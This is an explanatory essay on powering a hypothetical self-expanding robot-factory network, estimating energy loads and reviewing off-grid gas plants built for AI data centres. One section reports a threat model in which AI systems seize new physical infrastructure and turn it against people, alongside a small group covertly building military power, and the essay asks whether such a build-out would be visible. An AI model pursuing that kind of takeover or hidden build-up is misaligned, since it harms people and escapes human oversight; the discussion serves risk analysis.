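# Off-Grid and Behind-the-Meter Power for a Self-Expanding Network of Robot Factories

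## What is a self-expanding factory network, and why does its electricity matter?

A self-expanding factory network is a group of highly automated factories whose output includes robots, machines and further factories. Nobody has built one. In the scenario that researchers on advanced AI discuss, AI systems do the engineering, planning and supervision, and robots do the physical work, such as cutting and welding parts, winding motors, assembling other robots, pouring foundations and installing the machines in the next building. Each new factory helps build more, so the network grows exponentially. Every step takes energy, both to run the machines and to make the steel, aluminium, glass and silicon for new ones.

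In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the institute Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) place such factories in the second of three stages. They expect AI to direct human workers first, which might raise physical output about tenfold. They then expect robots to take over all physical work, and very small machines to replace the robots later. In their account, the whole collection of factories copies itself, rather than any single robot. Each factory makes parts for machines that make parts for other machines, in a chain that eventually leads back to where it began.

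A modest precursor to such a network opened in Liuzhou, southern China, on 12 September 2026. UBTECH, a Chinese robot maker, designed the plant to make more than 10,000 robots a year, one about every ten minutes, and some of its own robots work on the line. People work there too, and UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work the robots do, according to Mixnews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026). At ten minutes each, 10,000 robots take about 1,700 hours, or some 200 eight-hour shifts. The same line running day and night could in principle make five times as many, which is one reason people expect so much from factories without human shifts.

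The Liuzhou robots unload, stack and carry components and help with final assembly. The components come largely from elsewhere. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Roboty tworzą roboty. W Chinach ruszyła pierwsza taka fabryka na świecie*, UBTECH's vice-president Pang Jianxin credits China's mature industrial base, which mass-produces the gears, actuators and sensors. Liuzhou is therefore part of an open network. An open network buys some of its materials and equipment from outside, such as chips and steel. A closed network makes all of them, so its robots also mine the quartz and iron ore, refine them and etch the chips.

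Whether a network is closed or open greatly affects when it could be built. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about the closed extreme, an AI population that could maintain and expand itself if every human died. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median is fifty. Much of Lee's case is that even if a robot does 99% of the job at a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there for the rest, and a modern economy has a very large number of such places. Cotra replies that broadly trained general-purpose robots will learn these odd jobs together. An open network avoids much of this dispute because it can buy whatever it cannot yet make, but it depends on suppliers,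 who can refuse an order and who know what they have sold.

### How fast could it grow?

Growth rate and doubling time are the two measures of speed that recur in this debate. The growth rate is the proportional increase per year, compounded continuously, and the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate. A network that doubles every year has a growth rate of 0.69 per year. At that rate, one factory becomes 32 after five years and 1,024 after ten. If doubling takes two years, one factory becomes 32 after ten years.

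Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that robots could double in about a year with present physical technology, provided that cheap AI does all the thinking. They use two methods, and the one they trust more starts with US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings, plant and equipment it held. If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the sector would reproduce its stock in roughly two years. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which makes the doubling time slightly longer. The calculation also leaves out wages, roughly half of production costs, but robots would probably cost less than people, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the gain from running all night to outweigh the remaining cost. Very capable AI managers might then cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

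The other route is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its own price. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and matches the better workers might do six times as much, worth $240,000 a year, against a production cost of perhaps $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar regard this as too simple, because the $100,000 assumes space in existing factories, whose owners spread the building cost over many years. If they spread it over ten, a network doubling every twelve months would face ten times the charge. New factories would also have to go up in weeks instead of the usual one to two years. Both problems mostly disappear at a doubling time of about two years, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about one year, assuming that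 human mental work makes up half the present cost of a robot.

Both results are order-of-magnitude estimates. The note is explicitly rough, and its wording shifts from "on the order of a year" in the main text to "a few years" in the appendix. The arithmetic could also be off in either direction. Growth could be faster because new machines would start producing before the two years were up. With continuous compounding, a stock that can make its own equal in 2.1 years doubles in about 17 months. Growth could be slower because the calculation ignores the need to replace worn-out machines and treats the value added by a bakery as if it could be turned into lathes. Still, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure from much more detailed data on what each US industry buys from the others.

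Construction times are the hardest fact to reconcile with a one-year doubling. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, that a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. A two-year build does not fit within a one-year doubling, so the fast estimate depends on Chinese speeds or better becoming normal. Parts also limit early growth. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that present output of reducers, the precision gears between a motor and a joint, would cap production near 500,000 a year. They expect that cap to rise, and they deliberately leave out robots that build robots, so their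 numbers describe the start of the expansion better than its later growth.

The factory-based estimate has a larger gap for a group that wants to be independent. National accounts list power stations under utilities, so the manufacturing sector's capital leaves out most of the power plants that supply it. Davidson and Hadshar's factories in effect buy electricity from a supplier that already has plenty. A network that must also build its own power supply has more equipment to copy in every doubling.

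### Why a small group's factories would matter

Large undertakings have always needed many people to agree to take part. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives the examples of the Manhattan Project, which had 130,000 workers at its peak, and Amazon, which takes 1.5 million people to run. If AI systems can replace most of such a workforce, a small group no longer needs those people's agreement. The profile suggests that a group with a very large lead in AI might then seize power by "rapidly building up a secret military force", though it presents this as one of the more speculative routes. It also gives reasons why power might stay spread out: AI may turn out less capable than feared, competitors may catch up, and governments, voters and the press will defend their own position if they can tell what is going on.

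A factory network matters to this worry because its output compounds. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles yearly, a two-year head start means four times the production, including of weapons. Davidson and Hadshar add a version without human plotters, in which AI systems gain control of new physical infrastructure and use it against people. In either version, a lead in software becomes coercive power only through mines, mills, factories and the electricity that runs them.

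### The sceptics' objection and the reply

Sceptics think this physical build-out would take too long for a lead in AI to turn quickly into dominance. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* makes this case against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who forecast 100-gigawatt computing clusters and huge robot workforces within a few years. The article argues that his forecast is circular, because the robots meant to mine the resources must come from factories built from those same resources. Expanding production of an advanced product requires expanding production of every component in it. People are also slow to plan and approve projects. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spent $20 million and several years just planning its next collider.

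Lee gives the example of Starship, whose sidewalk delivery robots worked well when he visited. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still far from ubiquitous. He suspects that some mixture of repair costs, reliability problems and thin margins slowed their spread. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* questions whether a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing holding technology back. If it isn't, adding millions of AI workers speeds up only part of the process.

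Electricity is a concrete example of the objection, because a new factory cannot always get enough power from the grid when it needs it. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* (2025) describes this problem for the computing industry. Many utilities cannot quickly supply a large new customer because they lack spare generation and transmission. Without spare transmission, the extra generation must be in the right place, and power available three hundred miles away may be of no use. Robot factories would face the same delays. On the sceptical view, a group with superior AI would therefore have to wait years for power stations and lines, in full view of the utility and the planning authorities, and rivals would use those years to catch up.

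Others reply that the group need not join the queue, because it could burn gas on its own site, or cover land with solar panels and store the surplus in batteries for the night. The modest version of this reply is that a few factories could run this way with equipment on sale today. The stronger version is that the network could also make the generating equipment, so that power and factories expand together. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sketches solar panels so light that they would, within days, generate as much energy as was used to make them.

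The modest reply deals with the utility's queue but leaves most of the sceptics' other points unanswered. Panels, turbines and batteries are industrial products with long supply chains. An open network can buy as many as the market will sell it, but a closed one must first make glass, silicon and copper wire, so it faces a smaller version of the circular problem described in the Nautilus article. The disagreement is therefore partly about which kind of network people have in mind. Someone may consistently believe that a small open network could power itself next year and that a closed one is decades away.

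### The vocabulary of power supply

Power is the rate at which something uses or produces energy, and energy is the total over time. Engineers measure a factory's power in megawatts (MW) and its energy use in megawatt-hours (MWh). *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, an earlier post in the same series, assumes that a working humanoid robot draws about 1 kilowatt, a thousandth of a megawatt. At that rate, the 10,000 robots that Liuzhou should produce in a year would draw 10 MW if they all worked at once. Over a full day they would use 10 MW times 24 hours, or 240 MWh. The machines around them would add to both figures.

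A generator's capacity factor is its average output divided by its rated output. If 10 MW of solar panels average 2 MW over the year because of nights, clouds and low sun, their capacity factor is 20%. A site that needs a steady 10 MW would need 50 MW of these panels, plus batteries to supply power at night. Gas engines that average 90% of their rated output could supply the same site with about 11 MW of capacity.

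Three further terms describe where the power comes from and who controls it. A factory that runs on its own gas engines, with no line to the public grid, is off-grid. Solar panels on the roof of a grid-connected factory are behind the meter because they sit on the factory's side of the utility's meter, which records only the power the factory still buys. In its broad sense, the term also covers generation at off-grid sites. Captive power is generation that the user owns or that is dedicated to that user. A steelworks that runs its own power station has captive power, whether or not it also has a line to the grid.

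A factory network needs energy to build its machines as well as to run them. Embodied energy is all the energy spent on making a thing, from raw materials to installation. If mining, smelting and shaping steel took 18 megajoules per kilogram, a 100 kg steel frame would embody 1,800 megajoules, or 500 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a 1-kilowatt robot for about three weeks. A factory that makes ordinary goods uses this energy once, when it is built, and then works for decades. A network that doubles every year has to build as much equipment each year as it already has, and the energy for that has to come from the power supply it has already built.

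To judge whether self-generation overcomes the sceptics' objections, we therefore need to answer three questions. Can such a network run on gas, sunlight and batteries without a utility? How fast can its power supply grow, given that every panel and turbine takes energy to make? Would anyone outside the network see it happening?

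## How much energy would such a network use?

A robot factory that buys its metal, battery cells and chips needs little more energy than any other engineering works. A network that starts from ore also has to run smelters and furnaces, and one that keeps expanding has to make the buildings and machines for its next site. A network that made 100,000 robots a year, ten times what UBTECH plans for Liuzhou, would produce 6,000 tonnes of robots if each weighed 60 kg. If their materials took 100 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram to make, the total would be 600 million MJ a year, an average of 19 MW. The 100 MJ figure is a guess, and figures for the separate materials allow a better estimate.

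### The materials in a robot

Steel's energy use is the best documented. The *Sustainability Indicators Report 2025* (2025) from worldsteel, the industry's trade association, gives a 2024 world average of 20.95 MJ per kilogram of steel as cast. Mining, preparing and moving the raw materials make up about another tenth of the total for blast-furnace steel, according to worldsteel's *Energy use in the steel industry*, which brings the figure to about 23 MJ. The industry used about 50 MJ per kilogram in the 1960s, but the average has hardly changed since 2015, partly because turning ore into metal takes a minimum amount of energy in any furnace.

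The association does not specify whether it counts the electricity delivered or the fuel burned to generate it. The choice makes little difference for blast-furnace steel, which gets 70–80% of its energy from coal and only 10–15% from electricity. It could roughly double the figure for scrap melted in an electric arc furnace, where electricity supplies 50–70% of the energy.

Aluminium shows the difference more clearly. The World Economic Forum puts primary aluminium, meaning metal made from ore, at around 70 MJ per kilogram. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts smelting alone at roughly 15 MWh of electricity per tonne, or 54 MJ per kilogram. Refining the ore into alumina, an oxide powder, adds about 17 MJ per kilogram of metal. Refineries burned 1,188,250 terajoules of fuel to make 138.59 million tonnes of alumina in 2024, according to AlCircle's *Alumina refining fuel consumption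 hit 1 million TJ in 2024*. That is 8.6 MJ per kilogram of alumina, and a kilogram of metal needs about two kilograms of it, by a rule of thumb in the International Aluminium Institute's *Aluminium Carbon Footprint FAQs*. The two steps total 71 MJ, so the Forum's figure must count delivered electricity. If a power station with an efficiency of 40% supplied the smelter, the primary energy would be about 150 MJ per kilogram. Recycled aluminium takes about 5% of the energy of new metal.

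The rest of the budget uses rougher numbers. The values below for copper, plastics, battery cells, silicon and chips are round working assumptions, and some could be wrong by a factor of two. Copper takes a lot of energy to produce because typical ore now contains only about 0.5% metal, so producing a tonne of copper means digging and crushing some 200 tonnes of rock. This is getting worse. In Chile, ore grades fell by 25% between 2003 and 2013 while the mines' energy use rose by 46%. Solar-grade silicon takes a lot of electricity because producers smelt quartz into raw silicon, convert it to a gas to purify it, and then grow solid silicon again from the gas. Chips take far more energy for their weight than the other materials. A blank 300 mm wafer weighs only about 130 grams, and a chip factory (a fab) might use 1,000 kWh to process it.

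The weights are assumptions too. *The AI Industrial Explosion* predicts that a robot body will need parts similar to a car's, and the split here assumes aluminium makes up a third of the weight because a walking machine has to be light.

| Material | Energy (MJ/kg) | How the figure counts energy | Weight per robot (kg) | Energy per robot (MJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 23 | Mostly coal; basis for electricity unstated | 17 | 390 |
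| Aluminium, from ore | 70 | Delivered | 20 | 1,400 |
| Copper | 40 | Delivered (assumed) | 5 | 200 |
| Plastics and rubber | 80 | Mostly oil and gas, including feedstock (assumed) | 8 | 640 |
| Battery cells | 150 | Delivered (assumed) | 8 | 1,200 |
| Magnets, circuit boards, other | 300 | Delivered (assumed) | 2 | 600 |
| Chips | 30,000 | Delivered (assumed) | 0.02 | 600 |
| Solar-grade silicon | 250 | Delivered (assumed) | none | none |
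| Total | | | 60 | 5,030 |

This comes to 84 MJ per kilogram of robot, or 16 MW for the whole output, not counting waste. *Soft yet Effective Robots via Holistic Co-Design* (2025) sets out a method for calculating a robot's manufacturing footprint that also counts the material machines cut away, the moulds and supports, and the parts that fail inspection. If the factory uses 50% more metal than ends up in the robots, the total rises to about 6,000 MJ per robot, which is 100 MJ per kilogram and 19 MW. The match with the opening guess is partly luck, because doubling the assumed figures for battery cells and chips would add about 6 MW, while remelting the network's own offcuts would recover most of the wasted energy.

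Somewhat more than half of the 19 MW is electricity. The rest is coal, gas and oil, some of which is used to make plastics or remove oxygen from iron ore. A network without fossil fuels would have to replace these uses too, for example by making hydrogen with electricity, so its electrical load would probably exceed 19 MW.

### Assembly, and the next factory

Turning materials into robots takes less energy than making the materials. If the parts of one robot spend 50 hours on machines that draw an average of 10 kW, including a share of the factory's lighting and ventilation, each robot takes 500 kWh. The year's output then needs an average of 5.7 MW, with about 570 machines running at any moment. The true figure could easily be half or three times as much. On these estimates, the network needs about 6 MW if it buys its materials and about 25 MW if it makes them.

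If the network doubles every year, each plant must also build another of the same size within the year. Suppose a plant has 100,000 square metres of floor and 600 machine tools weighing 5 tonnes each. At an assumed 3,000 MJ per square metre for the building and 50 MJ per kilogram for the machines, the new plant's embodied energy is 450 million MJ, which adds an average of 14 MW over the year.

The 25 MW covers only the plant that makes robots. A closed network must also copy its mines, smelters, fabs and power stations, which are much bigger. In the fastest-growing economy that *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates, robots are only 1.4% of the value of output, against 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. That is about $26 of buildings and machinery for every dollar of robots. If each of those dollars took only as much energy as a dollar of robots, the network would need another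 650 MW on top of the 25 MW.

This scaling method is crude. The post warns against reading the dollar shares too literally, and the method counts some energy twice because some of the machinery goes into other machinery. But a dollar of concrete and structural steel takes far more energy to make than a dollar of gears and circuit boards, so I expect 650 MW to be too low.

### Charging the robots and running their computers

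Running the robots takes far more energy than making them. At the 1 kW per robot that *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes, 100,000 working robots draw 100 MW. One robot working around the clock uses about 32,000 MJ in a year, against roughly 7,800 MJ for its materials and assembly, so within three months it uses as much energy as it took to make. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a paper on design principles for humanoids, adds that humanoids, unlike wheeled machines, use energy to keep their balance even when idle. A network free to choose its designs would probably put many robots on wheels or bolt them to the floor.

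The power used by the computers that direct the robots is the least certain part of the estimate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that one petaflop per second, a million billion calculations, is plausibly enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips delivers about 30 petaflops and draws about 12 kW. Since a person works only about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, one server can replace about 130 workers. A robot working around the clock replaces about four workers, so one server can direct about 32 robots, using about 370 watts per robot.

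Every 100 watts of computing per robot adds 10 MW to the load of 100,000 robots, so 370 watts adds 37 MW. If the robots needed ten times as much computing, it would add 370 MW, more than everything else in the example. The load could be higher still, because Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. More efficient AI models would reduce the load, while AI systems that do engineering and planning would add to it.

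| Load, for 100,000 robots made per year and 100,000 at work | Average power (MW) |
|---|---|
| Machining and assembly | 6 |
| Materials for the robots | 19 |
| A second robot plant each year | 14 |
| Charging the robots | 100 |
| Computers, at 370 W per robot | 37 |
| Total | 176 |

### Which loads can wait

An off-grid site has no utility to supply it when a generator fails or the sun sets, so it matters which of these loads can stop. The network can pause robot charging, within limits. The 8 kg of cells in the example would hold about 1.6 kWh, enough for an hour and a half of work, so a robot on continuous duty needs spare packs, which the network can charge when power is plentiful. Working through a 14-hour night on batteries would take about 70 kg of cells per robot, more than the robot weighs. For many jobs it would be cheaper to let the robots sit idle until morning.

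Machining can stop too, since a half-cut part does not spoil, but stopping slows growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates a doubling time of 1.2 years at today's plant hours and about half a year if every plant ran around the clock, so a network that shuts down at night gives up much of the advantage of not employing people.

Operators can turn down copper refining and the splitting of water into hydrogen because both use electric current in warm, water-based solutions that don't freeze when the current drops. Melting scrap steel is less flexible. The furnace can stop at once, but according to *Grid-Edge Energy-Flexible Technologies* (2025), a review of equipment that can vary its power use, it has to restart within half an hour, before the metal cools too far.

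Aluminium pots are the best-known load that has to keep running. Each pot is a steel tank in which current passes through alumina dissolved in molten salt, and the same current keeps the salt molten. *Thermal-Mass Coupled Modeling and Optimal Scheduling of Aluminum Smelting Loads* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the safe temperature as about 950–970°C. The salt must also stay 5–15°C above its freezing point, which maintains a frozen crust that protects the side walls from corrosion. A pot that gets too cold freezes, and one frozen pot can shut down the whole line because the pots share a single circuit. Restarting a line can cost tens of millions of dollars.

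The pots hold enough heat to get through short power dips, but not nearly enough for a night without power. Shen and colleagues cite industrial studies in which cuts of 10–30% in the current were physically feasible, though hard to achieve reliably. In *Industrial overcapacity can enable seasonal flexibility in electricity use*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a 10% reduction realistic without major changes to the plant, based on experience in the Chinese province of Yunnan, and treat 30% as a goal of ongoing research. For deeper cuts, a smelter has to shut down completely.

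They also model planned shutdowns. If about 30% of China's smelting capacity in 2050 were surplus to yearly demand, its smelters could largely stop from mid-November to mid-March and supply customers from stock. Their central estimate of the restart cost is about €14,000 per megawatt, though older reports imply nearly €97,000, and few smelters have ever restarted. A solar-powered network could also shut down its smelters in the dark months, but it would have to build more pots, and the extra capital would slow its growth.

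The example network would need only two or three smelting pots to supply 100,000 robots a year, since one pot running at 400,000 amperes, a normal current for a modern line, makes about three tonnes of aluminium a day. Together the pots would draw about 5 MW at most. That is a small load to protect with backup power, but smelting on such a small scale is also a reason to buy aluminium or remelt scrap until the network is much larger.

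Silicon reactors also need uninterrupted power, because they grow pure silicon over several days on rods that an electric current keeps at around 1,100°C. If the current fails, the rods cool and can crack, and the batch may be lost. Chip fabs depend on constant airflow, vacuum and temperature, so a very short power interruption can ruin wafers that have spent weeks in production. Data centres can postpone some work, such as training new models, but the computers that direct the robots must run whenever the robots do.

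### What 100 MW could serve

A constant load of 100 MW is a convenient size for comparing power supplies. If the network buys its materials and equipment, making 100,000 robots a year takes 6 MW of that. The other 94 MW could run about 69,000 robots and their computers, at 1.37 kW per robot, and the network could sell the remaining robots or put them to work elsewhere.

If the network makes its robots' materials and builds another robot plant every year, those activities use 39 MW, which leaves enough power for about 45,000 working robots. The network would still buy its smelters, furnaces, chip-making tools and most of its power equipment.

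A closed network could make far fewer robots with the same supply. If buildings and machinery take roughly 650 MW, making 100,000 robots a year would need more than 800 MW in all, so 100 MW would support about 12,000 robots a year, close to what UBTECH plans for Liuzhou. The actual number of robots could be several times smaller, because the estimate for buildings and machinery is probably low and the computing load might be much higher.

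## Can gas turbines, engines and fuel cells replace the utility?

Gas has already replaced the utility at a scale of about 100 MW in at least one place, a data centre in Virginia that has run on its own gas turbines since September 2025. Other companies are attempting ten or twenty times that size. A site that runs on its own generation, which engineers call an island, needs spare machines to cover breakdowns and must keep the current steady while equipment switches on and off.

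### How an islanded gas plant works

Large combined-cycle plants are the most efficient option, but also the hardest to get. They burn gas to spin one turbine, then use the hot exhaust to make steam that drives a second. The best turn about 60% of the gas's energy into electricity. But one large turbine can deliver 400 MW, four times what the example site needs, so a single breakdown would black out the whole site. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas examined 59 US data centres that have or plan their own power plants and found only one that intends to use turbines of this kind. Thomas runs Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects through permits and satellite images.

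The others use smaller machines. Aeroderivative turbines, adapted from jet engines, deliver about 35 to 50 MW each. GE Vernova sells a 35 MW model on a trailer and claims it can install one in 14 days. As a rough guide, these turbines convert 35–40% of the fuel's energy into electricity. Piston engines, which work much like a car's, range from about 0.5 to 20 MW and convert 40–48%. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction in a hot ceramic, without a flame, and convert perhaps 50–55%. Thomas reports that they also emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide than turbines, so developers use them where neighbours object to the pollution.

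At 40% efficiency, a steady 100 MW of electricity takes 250 MW of gas, or 21.6 million megajoules a day. A cubic foot of gas holds about 1.09 MJ, so the site would burn about 20 million cubic feet a day. A 1 GW site would need 0.2 billion, or about 0.15 billion with fuel cells. Oracle and OpenAI plan up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells at Project Jupiter, a data centre campus in New Mexico, and the pipeline for it would carry 400 million cubic feet a day, according to Source NM's *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review for NM data center* (2026). That is a similar 0.16 billion cubic feet a day per gigawatt.

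Because machines fail and need servicing, the site needs more of them than its load requires. In Troutman Pepper Locke's *Off-Grid Data Centers*, a law firm's report on the industry, the investor Peter Perri puts the reliability of any single power plant at about 90%, against 99.999% for the grid. The example site needs 23 engines of 4.5 MW to carry its 100 MW load. If each engine works 90% of the time, a site with 30 engines will fall short for about 70 hours a year, and one with 32 for about 7 hours. A few big machines need more spare capacity than many small ones. With 50 MW turbines, the site would need four, or 200 MW in all, to keep the shortfall to about 30 hours a year.

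Developers are aiming for similar availability. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that some islanded sites plan for 99% or 99.9% availability, which allows about 88 or 9 hours of shortfall a year. A robot factory could probably tolerate either if it protected the few loads that cannot stop, such as smelting pots and silicon reactors.

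Hot weather increases the number of spare turbines a site needs. Turbine makers rate their machines at 15°C, and output falls by 5–10% for every 10°C above that, according to *Dark Gigawatts*, a review by the infrastructure-risk firm Occam Edge. On a 45°C afternoon, a fleet of aeroderivative turbines might deliver a quarter less than its rating. A factory network built in the Texas desert for the cheap gas would have to buy extra turbines for the summer.

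The arithmetic for spares also assumes that engines fail independently, and they often don't. A fault in a shared control system or gas line can stop all of them at once. Occam Edge gives two examples from well-run islands. The Hawaiian island of Kauai lost all power in January 2024 after generation failed at one station. At Chevron's Wheatstone gas-export plant in Australia, a fault in one turbine or its instruments cut output by a quarter for about three days in 2023.

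Keeping the frequency steady is the least familiar part of the work. Generators spin in step with the current they produce, which alternates 60 times a second in the US. When the load exceeds the power going in, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. If it drops too far, protective switches disconnect generators to prevent damage, which increases the load on the rest. A national grid spreads a sudden change in load across thousands of generators, while an island has a few dozen at most. Occam Edge cites modelling by Vertiv, an equipment maker, in which the load on the generators could change by only about 1% per second, or 1 MW per second for the example site.

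Batteries make this manageable because they respond within milliseconds. Twenty-six months before its blackout, Kauai lost a plant carrying 60% of the island's load. Batteries at four other plants responded within 50 milliseconds, and less than 4% of customer load lost power. The batteries don't need to last long. Thomas notes that some Caterpillar engines go from zero to full output in about seven seconds, and covering for a lost 50 MW turbine for ten minutes takes only about 8 MWh.

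A robot factory could also switch off some of its robot chargers almost instantly when a generator fails. The chargers account for about 69 MW of the load in the 100 MW example if the network buys its materials.

### What data centres have announced, and what runs

Data centres are the best evidence of how quickly an industrial user can get power without a utility. Thomas reports that connecting one to the grid in northern Virginia can take as long as seven years. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, avoided the wait at Colossus 1, its data centre in Memphis, by bringing in mobile gas generators from June 2024. It switched on the first computers by early September. xAI has since connected the site to the grid, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*, so Colossus 1 is good evidence for a fast start but provides little evidence about running off-grid for years.

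Colossus 2 is bigger and has kept adding turbines. Its computers are in Memphis, but most of its turbines are just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators allowed portable machines to run for up to a year without an air permit. In March 2026 they approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines totaling about 1.2 GW, but Occam Edge found from state records that the site was running on 60 rented turbines on trailers, totaling 1,445 MW. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that by July the regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines and the plant's capacity was about 1,775 MW. A company with enough money can evidently assemble more than a gigawatt of gas power in about a year.

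Few others have managed it. Thomas sorts the 59 projects by how far they had got in mid-2026:

| Status | Projects | Capacity (GW) | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 | 60% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 | 36% |
| Power plant under construction | 6 | 1.1 | 1.2% |
| Running | 4 | 2.0 | 2.2% |
| Total | 59 | 88.9 | 100% |

The total was only 56 GW across 46 projects in February, according to Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, an earlier edition of the same research. By October, a separate count by MIT Technology Review had passed 115 GW at more than 100 plants, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (2026). Announced projects are not always being built, however. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* gives the example of Fermi America, which describes its Texas project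 as under construction although satellite images have shown no noticeable work for months. Fermi has no tenant and cannot raise the money without one.

Many of these projects also plan to use the grid in some way. Occam Edge tracks 12 projects, with 10.6 GW of announced capacity, in which on-site generation is the main source of power, and even some of those expect a grid connection later. Four sites on Thomas's list are running. Colossus 1 has a grid connection, and the gas plant at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, supplements a limited utility supply (Saxena, 2026, *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink*). Colossus 2 relies mainly on its turbines. The smallest of the four, a 132 MW plant in Sterling, Virginia, is the clearest off-grid case. Its developer, Vantage, trucked in eight turbines after the utility told it to expect a wait of many years, and the site has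 taken all its power from them ever since.

Holbrook and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis expect AI data centres to have about 3 GW of on-site power by the end of 2026, as does Thomas, but they are much more optimistic about how many of the outstanding orders and permits will become power stations. They count 75 GW of binding equipment orders, 20 GW of them from the second quarter of 2026 alone. Thomas expects between 5 and 13 GW to be running by the end of 2027, depending on delays. He has also found that only about 30% of proposed gas plants in the US have historically reached operation, according to Human Progress.

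### What has gone wrong

Project Jupiter has the best-documented delay. Its pipeline would run for about 17 miles from El Paso, including 0.63 miles across New Mexico state trust land. On 20 March 2026 the state's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused permission for that stretch (Source NM, *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline*, 2026). In late April the developers switched their plan from turbines to fuel cells, partly because of local opposition. The fuel cells need the same pipeline, and Garcia Richard refused again on 14 July, calling the burden on the state's water and other resources "extreme" (Bowling, *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline*, 2026).

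The federal government was much more helpful, and in May it cut its environmental review of the route across federal land from a year to 14 days. The pipeline company still had to move its target date from August 2026 to February 2027, according to Source NM's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026). Oracle says the project is on schedule. In October it was considering bringing the gas in by truck, according to Gentin's *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (2026). If a tanker of liquefied gas holds about 0.8 million cubic feet, the campus would need some 500 tankers a day at full power. The 100 MW example would need about 25, which is expensive but feasible.

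Jupiter's trouble matters for a factory network because a site with its own gas plant no longer depends on the power company but does depend on a pipeline company and on every authority along the route.

About a week after the second refusal, in July 2026, the turbines at an off-grid data centre in Virginia stopped for 24 hours. Axios does not name the site, but it was probably Vantage's, the only one in Virginia among the four that Thomas lists as running. Diesel generators kept the power on, but they added to air pollution from Canadian wildfire smoke. If all eight turbines stopped, the failures almost certainly had a common cause, because eight machines that each failed independently one day in ten would all be down together about once in 270,000 years. An islanded factory would also want backup diesels, with enough fuel for several days.

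Axios also cites reports that the Abilene campus went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. This is weaker evidence against gas, because cooling can fail at any data centre and Abilene also draws on the utility. Occam Edge found no major campus-wide outage in the public record up to July 2026, but it considers this weak reassurance because the sites are new and operators rarely report lost output.

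Air permits also cause delays. On 30 October 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit against xAI by the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, ruling that the Southaven turbines are not "mobile sources", according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. The ruling did not shut the turbines down. SpaceX had promised in August to replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

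A smaller plant can avoid the slowest reviews. Holbrook and colleagues explain that US rules require a full review, which can add years, when a plant could emit more than 250 tons of one pollutant a year at full output. For a 100 MW plant, that limit equals 0.26 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, which gas engines can achieve with catalysts on their exhausts. A 1 GW plant would have to emit a tenth as much per kilowatt-hour to stay under it. Even in the fastest states, an air permit can take a year or more.

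### Is it worth the trouble?

Critics think that off-grid data centres will prove slower, more expensive and less reliable than expanding the grid. Jigar Shah, an energy investor, told Axios that building them is "a flimsy way to deploy AI" and that much of the promised capacity won't materialise. Christian Okoye, who runs Occam Edge, says power engineers doubt that the sites can meet their reliability targets. Only one of the 12 projects his firm tracks has published enough information for outsiders to check whether it has meaningful spare capacity.

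Developers reply that speed is worth far more than efficiency. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of a power plant for an islanded data centre at about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing. They estimate that an AI company can earn up to $100 billion a year from that gigawatt, which would pay for the plant in about 20 days. Thomas puts the earnings at $10–12 billion a year, roughly what a data centre earns by renting out its chips, which would still pay for the plant in about six months. Neither earnings figure counts the cost of the chips, but even at the lower one, developers have reason to tolerate inefficient machines.

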